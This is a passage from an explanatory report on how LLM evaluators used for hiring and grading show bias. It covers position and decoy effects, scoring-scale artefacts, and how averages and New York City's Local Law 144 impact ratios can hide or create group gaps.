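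Newer models may be less likely to reward obvious padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they penalised filler but rewarded elaboration that seemed substantial. The most advanced models were nearly neutral. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026) found no advantage for long answers when models scored each answer separately against detailed criteria. That could be due to the separate scoring, the criteria or the models themselves.

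In 2026, Huo and colleagues used both direct scoring and pairwise comparison on the same recorded speech. SQ-LLM, a specialised judge, gave louder copies exactly the same average score as the originals but chose the louder copies in 59.1 percent of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to scores too coarse to register the preference, so the comparisons did not necessarily create it.

### Why a name is different from a style

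Some aspects of an answer's style are useful. Headings can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain more information. An evaluator that ignored style might agree less with human readers, so researchers have to decide how much influence is too much. By contrast, a candidate's name should have no influence on a hiring decision, and removing it need not reduce accuracy.

The proposed reasons for greater style bias in comparisons also apply poorly to names. Length is easier to judge beside a second example because it is a quantity, and a name is not. If models correct for bias when they see two demographic groups together, as they may have done in MALIBU, they have no such reason to correct when they see a long answer beside a short one. Comparison could therefore strengthen a model's preference for length while weakening its preference for a demographic group.

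Rozado found a stronger preference for women in comparisons than in separate scoring, which suggests the opposite, though lower noise may explain the difference. Cues outside the text can also bias separate scores, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* showed with source labels.

PRePair would probably do little to reduce bias between two résumés that differ only in name. It helps when analyzing each answer separately exposes a flaw that distinguishes them. Emily's and Lakisha's résumés would produce much the same analysis, so an evaluator that had to choose could still base its choice only on the names or the order. If the name affected the separate analyses, PRePair could even pass that bias on to the final choice.

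Style bias can distort a test for demographic bias, as it probably did when Chen and Xiao's models favoured résumés with an extra section. To avoid this, both versions of a text need to match in length, tone and layout.

Language is the clearest example of a feature that is both a matter of style and a cue to the writer's group. Scoring answers separately reveals a language bias that comparisons within one language miss. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that separate scores shifted substantially with the language of an answer, while the accuracy of comparisons within each language remained high and stable. If two answers are both in Italian, for example, any bonus or penalty the evaluator gives to Italian cancels out when they are compared. A comparison can reveal that bias only if the two answers are in different languages.

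## How order and the other candidates change a ranking

When an evaluator compares candidates, its verdict on one can depend on that candidate's position in the prompt and on the other candidates. Either effect can make a fair evaluator look biased between groups or hide real bias.

### Strong candidates gain from being first, weak ones from being last

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all of which now have successors. The résumés were for engineers, nurses, journalists and real estate agents, at four levels of quality. Each model was given two résumés of the same quality, in both orders, and chose the stronger candidate. In the main test, both candidates had the same gender and common White American names. The table shows how often each model chose the first candidate at a temperature of 1.

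| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models also switched from favouring the first option to favouring the last when they chose paint colours for a child's room, so the effect isn't limited to hiring. With three résumés in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle one at least 82 percent of the time at every quality level except the best.

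These figures are probably higher than an employer would see, because the way Yin and colleagues selected résumés favours large order effects. They chose closely matched résumés and kept only sets in which each résumé won in at least one order.

The direction of the order effect also varies between models and tasks. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), AI agents shopped for products. Being listed first raised a product's chance of being chosen by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 35 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For human shoppers, the effect was 4 points and not statistically significant. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that most models concentrated their choices near the top of the list. The effect was small in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where AI judges ranked five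 chatbot responses. Depending on its position, a response was ranked first between 17.9 and 22.4 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected if position had no effect.

### Breaking ties or distorting judgement

Position may merely break ties, which does little harm to the quality of the choice, or it may make a model reject a candidate it would otherwise prefer. Yin and colleagues distinguish the two by running each pair in both orders at two temperatures. A preference is *robust* if the same résumé wins in both orders at temperature 0 and still wins more than half the time at temperature 1. It is *fragile* if position decides the choice at temperature 0 but one résumé wins more than half the time at temperature 1. If neither résumé does, the model is *indifferent*.

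Their numerical example shows why the extra randomness helps. Suppose a model values one candidate at 5 and another at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without noise, the first candidate always wins, so the two look equal over both orders. If the first candidate's value instead varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, the weaker candidate wins 62.5 percent of the time when listed first, while the better one wins 87.5 percent when listed first. Over both orders, the better candidate wins 62.5 percent of comparisons.

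Five of the twelve combinations of model and résumé quality showed a fragile preference of this kind. In the clearest case, Llama chose one mediocre résumé over the other 66 percent of the time. In the other four, the preferred résumé won only 54 to 57 percent of comparisons, so a candidate who lost because of order was only slightly better by the model's own standard. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found position bias mostly where the model valued two options almost equally.

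Roy and colleagues have stronger evidence of distorted judgement, because they knew which résumé was better. They made stronger and weaker versions by adding or removing qualifications, and 15 experts checked the intended order. All four models they tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. The prompt allowed ties, so some of the other results may have been ties rather than wins for the weaker candidate, but the stronger candidate still missed many wins because of its position. In lists of four, the models were still most likely to choose the strongest candidate overall, but they chose it less often the nearer it was to the top.

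Noise alone would be expected to reverse no more than half of a model's verdicts when two candidates swap places. If the model picks candidate A with probability *p* in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50 percent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal rate above that limit, 55.4 percent, across four older families of open models. Position bias can be present at any reversal rate, so a rate below 50 percent would not have ruled it out. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early use of the swap test, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 18 percent of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56 percent.

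### Order compared with gender

Yin and colleagues also ran 1,024 comparisons per model between a man and a woman. The table gives the results at temperature 1. The favoured position is the one the model chose more often when both candidates had the same gender.

| Model | Chose the favoured position | Chose the woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.8% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 84.3% | 58.9% |
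| Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 60.7% |

The paper's main text gives 72.3 percent for Llama's favoured position, the figure you get by counting the wrong position as favoured for the good résumés. The detailed results support 86.5 percent.

Order clearly mattered more than gender in this test, partly because of how the résumés were selected. In Rozado's comparisons, which used résumés drawn at random within a profession, position mattered only about twice as much as gender. It is less certain that order matters more than demographics when newer models rank applications of mixed quality. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

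Preferences for individual names make the gender figures harder to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names suggest White American men. The test used only four men's and four women's names, so a preference for a few of them could shift the result for a gender.

### How position can imitate or hide a group bias

Suppose an evaluator simply picks the first candidate in a share *s* of comparisons. In the rest, it chooses the White name with probability *p*. If the White name is listed first in a share *f* of all comparisons, then:

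*White names' win rate* = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

| Choices decided by position (*s*) | White name listed first (*f*) | White name preferred otherwise (*p*) | White names' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 58% |

An evaluator with no preference between names can produce a 58 percent win rate for White names if it favors the first position and the researcher lists White names first too often. An evaluator with a strong preference for White names can produce the same rate even when the order is balanced, if position decides four-fifths of its choices and names can influence only the rest. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models prefer text written by models, warns that this second problem may affect its own results.

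Reporting the win rate separately for each position distinguishes these evaluators. With the unbiased evaluator, White names would win 90 percent of comparisons when listed first and 10 percent when listed second. With the biased one, they would win 98 and 18 percent. For each evaluator, the difference between the two win rates is *s*, and the lower rate divided by 1 − *s* is *p*.

The same calculation suggests that position hid much of GPT-4o-mini's preference for women in Yin and colleagues' data. With good résumés, where the model favoured the second candidate, women won 41 percent of comparisons when listed first and 94 percent when listed second. If position decided 53 percent of the choices, women won about 87 percent of the others, compared with 67 percent overall. With weak résumés, the model always chose the second candidate, so the even split between men and women doesn't show whether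 it preferred either gender. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between the best résumés depended little on position, and women won 71 percent of them.

### Swapping, rotating and shuffling

Running a pair in both orders balances position, but reversing a list of three doesn't, because the middle candidate stays in the middle. This matters because GPT-4o-mini often picked the middle candidate as the winner. Roy and colleagues ran all 24 possible orders for lists of four. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, which is too many to run for every batch.

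Rotation needs only five lists for five candidates. The researcher moves the last candidate to the top each time, until everyone has appeared once in every position. However, most candidates keep the same neighbours, so a weak résumé that makes the next one look good will keep helping the same person. Reshuffling the list for each request avoids this, but it balances positions only on average, so it needs more requests. Vohra and Ravikiran balanced both position and résumé quality with Graeco-Latin squares, which need only four lists of four.

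None of these controls undoes the masking described above. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend repeating comparisons many times at a higher temperature. The earlier payroll clerk example shows why this can work. Suppose the evaluator adds 0.05 points for a White name and 0.1 for being listed first. With noise of 0.02, Emily's win rate over both orders is only 52 percent, versus 96 percent without the position bonus. With noise of 0.3, it is about 55 percent with or without the bonus. The higher temperature removes the masking, but it also makes the name preference harder to detect from a few comparisons.

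### Irrelevant candidates and decoys

A ranking can also change because of a candidate that has no chance of winning. Under the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) traces this principle to Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio *P*(A) ÷ *P*(B) stays the same whatever the other options are. If A and B each win half the time, and a new candidate C takes 10 percent of the choices, A and B should fall to 45 percent each.

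The principle is too strict for some reasonable choices. If C is a near-copy of A, it may take most of its share from A, as a new blue bus would draw passengers from an otherwise identical red bus rather than from cars. Bias probes create this situation when they put near-copies of one résumé in a batch. A rise in A's share when C joins is harder to justify, because it breaks a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to win.

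Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke even this weaker rule. In one task, the models hired a nurse for a job that required clinical decision-making and patient care equally:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

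C is worse than A in both respects, but has more patient care experience than B. C is therefore a decoy for A, and the decoy effect is any increase in A's chances when C joins the list. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every order of the candidates. The decoy raised the favoured candidate's chances in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. The exception with GPT-4 was mechanical engineering, where an effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it was meant to help. A detailed warning about decoys made no significant difference on average.

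The decoy's gender also affected GPT-3.5's choices. A decoy helped only a candidate of the same gender, and in two occupations a male decoy lowered the chances of the better-qualified woman. GPT-4 showed no significant difference overall. GPT-3.5 could therefore appear to prefer men partly because the batch included several weak male candidates.

These results come from two models that OpenAI has since replaced, and each candidate had only two qualifications. Real résumés are harder to compare, so it may be less obvious that one candidate dominates another. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a later shopping study by Bösch (2025), in which decoys influenced the products that AI agents chose.

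Tripathi and colleagues describe a design that could test real applications. The evaluator ranks A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B listed in the same places both times. The researcher then checks whether A and B swap ranks. In a hiring test, C and D could be the same weak résumé, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

### Why mean ranks from different batches do not match

A group's mean rank depends on the other candidates in the batch, even if the evaluator has fixed preferences and ignores decoys. An unbiased evaluator would rank Emily second in a batch with one stronger candidate and three weaker ones, but fourth in a batch with three stronger candidates and one weaker one.

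The number of candidates from each group also affects the ranking. The next table uses the almost deterministic evaluator from the earlier example, which ranks a White name above a name from any other group in 96 percent of comparisons between identical résumés.

| White names in a batch of five | Mean rank of White names | Mean rank of other names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 3.92 |
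| 3 | 2.08 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 2.54 | 4.85 |

The White names' mean rank more than doubles even though the preference never changes, because White candidates increasingly compete with each other. The gap between the two groups stays at 2.31 places. When the résumés are identical and there are only two groups, that gap equals the batch size multiplied by the difference between the win rate and 50 percent, so the same preference would produce a gap of 1.85 places in a batch of four.

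This shortcut fails when résumés differ in quality or when a third group's results affect the other two unequally. Researchers cannot, for instance, directly compare the mean ranks from FAIRE's batches of five with those from the Texas team's batches of four. They can isolate the effect of a name by keeping all the résumés and positions in a batch fixed and exchanging only the names.

### When the context belongs in the result

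A bias that appears only in batches matters to an employer that ranks applicants that way, because a woman could actually lose her place when a weak man joins the list. An employer that scores every applicant separately can ignore it. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests, and Roy and colleagues likewise assess the whole configured system rather than the model alone.

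The same applies to order. If a researcher happens to list White names first too often, the gap is a defect of the test. But if an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, and one group's surnames tend to come earlier, position bias will create a real difference in who gets interviews. A test that balances the order would not detect that difference, though it would still occur in hiring.

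An employer therefore needs two tests. A balanced test shows whether names themselves affect the ranking, and a test with the employer's own batch sizes, mix of applicants, listing order and temperature shows how each group fares in practice. Yin and colleagues' high-temperature method can reveal a preference that position bias hides, but applicants ranked at temperature 0 would still face the full position bias.

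## How score scales and averages hide or create bias

Scoring candidates one at a time removes the influence of the other candidates, but each score still depends on the rest of the prompt, which includes a scale, a description of each score and sometimes a scored example. Changing any of these can change the scores, and an average can hide changes in individual candidates' scores.

### The scoring prompt as context

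*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept the answers the same and changed only the scoring instructions. The standard prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and contained no example. Other versions reversed or shuffled the descriptions, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked 5. Five models, all of which now have successors, scored 2,780 answers at temperature 0. The table shows the share of answers that got a different score than under the standard prompt.

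| Model | Reversed order | Shuffled order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

Most of the scores that changed moved by one point. Some might also have changed if the standard prompt had been run again, a check that Li and colleagues do not report. GPT-4o's overall accuracy stayed about the same. Its correlation with human scores was 0.57 under the standard prompt and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the other orders and labels.

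Reference answers had more influence. The researchers began the study after they added one example of a 4-point response to a prompt for judging a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated responses shift. A reference marked between 1 and 4 pulled the scores given by DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models towards that mark. A reference marked 5 also moved many scores, but it produced some of the best agreement with people, so a large shift can be an improvement.

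In a counterfactual test, Emily's and Lakisha's copies of the payroll clerk's résumé go through the same prompt, so any shift that affects both scores equally cancels out when they are compared. Average scores can mislead when the evaluator scores different groups with different prompts. If an employer uses one rubric for clerks and another for drivers, and more women apply to be clerks, the average scores of men and women could differ even if the evaluator ignored gender.

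A marked example also puts a second candidate into the prompt, which makes direct scoring a little like comparison. If the example were a strong résumé with a man's name, every woman would be scored with a man's résumé in the same prompt. Li and colleagues used no group cues, so their results do not show whether this contrast would affect the women's scores.

### Scores that crowd towards the middle

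Evaluators may also avoid the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rate patients' drawings of a clock, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0, for a drawing nobody would recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The test set had about 100 drawings at each score. Of the 97 drawings that human raters had scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 they had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4.

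Some crowding towards the middle is unavoidable, because any scoring error on a drawing that deserves a 0 must raise its score. But GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34 percent of drawings, compared with 26 percent for an image model that was trained for the task and was subject to the same limit. Zhang and colleagues think LLMs may have learned from human feedback to avoid extreme ratings.

GPT-5 may also have been unable to tell the top two levels apart. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. The researchers take this as a sign of reluctance to use the top score where it belongs, but a rater that was merely reluctant should still give its few 5s mostly to the best drawings.

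Changing the prompt helped only partly. When GPT-5 received 30 marked examples, five for each score, its accuracy rose from 22 to 52 percent on the best drawings but only from 35 to 41 percent on the worst. Removing the medical language from the prompt made the scores crowd even more at the top.

The study did not compare demographic groups, but we can calculate how crowding would affect a gap between them. Suppose an evaluator's internal ratings average 3.2 for one group and 2.8 for another, each with a standard deviation of 1. Crowding then pulls every rating towards 3, and the evaluator reports each one as a whole number from 1 to 5.

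| Distance from 3 that remains | Gap in inner ratings | Gap in reported scores | Standardised gap in reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| One fifth | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Halving the distances halves the score gap but barely changes the standardised gap, because the spread of scores shrinks too. With severe crowding, nearly every candidate gets a 3, and rounding removes most of the remaining gap. The candidates' inner ratings are in the same order in all three rows, so a comparison based on them would show the same preference in each.

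Crowding can also disadvantage a group even when the evaluator doesn't react to candidates' names. If one group has more candidates who deserve a 5, and the evaluator gives most such candidates a 4, that group loses more points.

### Equal averages and unequal shortlists

Employers who score applicants separately usually care about who reaches the shortlist. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested whether average scores predict who does in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* Ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters judged whether candidates suited one of four jobs, and each candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". The researchers then drew pools of eight candidates, one from each combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups, and selected those with the highest scores.

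For each model, job and group, the study compared the group's gap with White men in average score to its gap in selection rate. The two gaps were only weakly correlated (0.13), so the gap in average scores was a poor guide to the gap in selection. When the same models graded essays by native speakers and learners of English, the correlation was 0.89.

Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference to how the scores were distributed. The essay scores were fairly balanced, while the résumé scores were heavily skewed, with a few candidates far below the rest. One extremely low score can pull down a group's average, but it rules out only one of that group's candidates. The essay groups also differed in their command of English, which probably produced larger gaps that were easier to detect.

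The researchers propose the rank-biserial correlation instead, which uses only the order of the scores:

*index* = (share of pairs group A wins) − (share of pairs group B wins)

Each pair consists of one candidate from each group, and the one with the higher score wins. The index rescales the win rate to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for parity, so a win rate of 75 percent gives an index of 0.5. For résumés, the index had a correlation of 0.86 with the selection gap.

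Suppose an evaluator scores the same four payroll résumés under White names and then under Black names, out of 100:

| Example | Scores under White names | Scores under Black names | Gap in averages | Index | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 91, 90, 27 | 80, 78, 74, 68 | 0 | 0.5 | Top three all White |
| B | 95, 94, 20, 16 | 60, 58, 55, 52 | 0 | 0 | Top two all White |

In example A, the index shows a preference for White names even though both groups average 75. The White names win 12 of the 16 possible pairs and lose the other 4, so the index is 12/16 − 4/16, or 0.5.

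Example B shows that the index can fail too. Each group wins eight pairs, so the index is 0, yet an employer who interviews the top two candidates would see only White candidates. An index based on all pairs gives a pair at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the cutoff. Part of the high correlation that Cyberey and colleagues found also arises because the index and the shortlists both come from the order of the same scores.

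The experiment used the mixed procedure, in which a model scores candidates separately and software sorts them. Some of the disagreement between scores and rankings can therefore arise without the evaluator comparing two people, and may reflect only whether the scores are averaged or used to count who comes out ahead.

### Changes that cancel out

Averages can also look fair even when changing the name on a résumé changes an individual's score. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied hiring systems in which one model summarises a résumé and another judges the summary. The first model wrote a four-sentence summary of each résumé under each of eight names, one for each combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups. Three sentences reported facts and the fourth evaluated the candidate's fit for a job.

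GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 9B then rated each candidate's fit from 1 to 10, based on the original résumé, the full summary or only the evaluative sentence. The summaries almost never contained the candidate's name, so the name could affect the rating only by changing how the summary was worded. The table covers 5,000 sets of eight, with summaries written by Gemma.

| Judge and text | Sets with any difference in score | Sets with a difference of 2 or more | Chance that two names fall on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6 |
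|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, résumé | 47.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, evaluative sentence | 57.1% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full summary | 40.2% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma, résumé | 27.2% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma, evaluative sentence | 43.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma, full summary | 32.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o-mini read only the evaluative sentence, the eight groups' scores did not differ significantly, so a test of group averages would have found no bias. Yet in one set out of seven, the best and worst scores for the same résumé were at least two points apart, though no group consistently gained or lost.

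Scoring the original résumés did reveal a small group bias, with Black and Hispanic women tending to score highest and White men lowest. The study is therefore not evidence that averages generally hide bias when a model reads résumés directly.

Much of the instability may have little to do with names. Nghiem and colleagues ran each summary twice with different random seeds. When changing the name produced an unusually large shift in the tone of the evaluative sentence, rerunning the same name also produced one in 72 to 88 percent of cases. An employer could therefore rerun each résumé and send unstable cases to a person, without knowing any applicant's group.

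A similar cancellation appears in the yes-or-no hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to two otherwise identical candidates in 7.4 percent of pairs. It approved only the Black candidate in 904 pairs and only the White candidate in 871, so the overall gap was close to zero. Gemma 4 31B changed its answer in 2.3 percent of pairs, but those changes favoured Black candidates often enough to produce a significant gap. Gao and colleagues don't report rerunning the test with the same name, so noise may account for some of the changes.

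### What very large scoring tests found

Direct scoring can detect small average preferences if the sample is large enough. In the experiment described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An, Huang, Lin and Tai, 2025), models gave separate scores from 0 to 100 to about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They favoured women but mostly disadvantaged Black men. The five models tested, all since replaced, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

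In the detailed results, which are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. With equal numbers in each group, a test of race alone would show a gap of only 0.07 points between Black and White candidates, because the lower scores for Black men largely cancel the higher scores for Black women.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can change who passes a cutoff. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would get an interview. Compared with White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get one, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and White women 1.4 points more likely.

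If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the figures for Black men imply a standard deviation of about 8 points and a standardised gap of about 0.04. Vohra and Ravikiran found a racial gap of the same size but could not distinguish it from chance. Detecting a gap this small reliably would take roughly 10,000 separate résumés in each group, and An and colleagues had far more. A null result from a few hundred scores is weak evidence against such a small preference.

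The audit by Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real job postings and also found racial gaps without having the model compare candidates with each other. The table shows the approval rate for White candidates minus the rate for Black candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap | Candidates favoured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | White |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | Black |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Black |
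| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Black |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | Black |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Black |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | Black |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | Black |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | Black |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | Black |

The last two gaps are not significant after correction for testing 14 models. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant gap. GPT-oss-120b's results call for particular caution because the model approved 13 percent of candidates in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test with the same prompt.

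Leaving out ties makes these gaps look much larger. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91 percent of applicants, so most pairs received the same answer. Among the 1,396 pairs with different answers, the White candidate won 68 percent, close to the 71 percent in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of human employers.

Studies with large samples can still disagree about the direction of a bias. An and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a score out of 100, found that it favoured women. Gao and colleagues, who asked it for a yes or no, found that it favoured men. Both showed it one candidate at a time, but they used different résumés and may have used different versions of the model, so the answer format is only one possible explanation for the disagreement.

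### How New York City turns scores into a bias measure

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculations in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). When a tool scores candidates, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates:

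*scoring rate* = share of a group that scores above the median

*impact ratio* = group's scoring rate ÷ highest scoring rate of any group

In the rule's example, an employer scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". Fifty men (54.3 percent) and 34 women (44.7 percent) score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 44.7 ÷ 54.3, or 0.82. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and gender. The rule requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

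An earlier draft compared the groups' average scores. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the proposed measures, found that this comparison consistently missed bias. It describes the median version as an improvement but still unreliable, because using the median amounts to assuming that half of all applicants succeed.

Few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 people with White names and 100 equally qualified people with Black names apply to be payroll clerks, and the median score is 70:

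| Score | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 20 | 5 |
| 71 to 89 | 30 | 45 |
| 51 to 69 | 30 | 45 |
| 50 or less | 20 | 5 |

Half of each group scores above 70, so both scoring rates are 50 percent and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer sets the cutoff for interviews at 90, it will interview 20 White candidates and five Black ones. The ratio of those selection rates is 0.25.

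The evaluator in this example spreads White candidates' scores more widely and keeps Black candidates' scores near the middle. Holistic AI warned of a related problem in a January 2023 public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), saying that scores with two peaks could make the measure misleading.

*Local Law 144* suggests comparing whole distributions, such as with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each group at or below each score and finds where those shares differ most. At the boundaries between the bands above, the largest difference is 15 percentage points, since 95 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of White candidates score below 90. With 100 people in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the test could miss this bias too. Comparing selection rates at the employer's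 cutoff would be more direct.

The rule already requires selection rates when the tool itself decides who moves forward. If the tool in the example applied the cutoff of 90, the auditor would have to report the ratio of 0.25. If the tool only produced scores and a recruiter applied the same cutoff, the required calculation would give 1.00.

Tied scores cause another problem, because the scoring rate counts only scores above the median. If most applicants get a 4 out of 5, the median is 4 and the scoring rate becomes the share who get a 5. If more than half get a 5, nobody is above the median and the ratio is undefined. This could happen in practice, since DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers under Li and colleagues' standard prompt.

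The ratio can also hide bias because auditors must normally use records of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. If the women who applied were better qualified than the men, an evaluator could mark every woman down and still produce a ratio of 1.00. A counterfactual test would reveal the penalty, but DCWP allows test data only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit.

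The rule covers rankings but gives no separate calculation for them. If a tool only ranked the 200 payroll applicants, its auditor would have to decide how many places counted as selection. With 25 places, the impact ratio for Black candidates would be 0.25, and with 100 places it would be 1.00.
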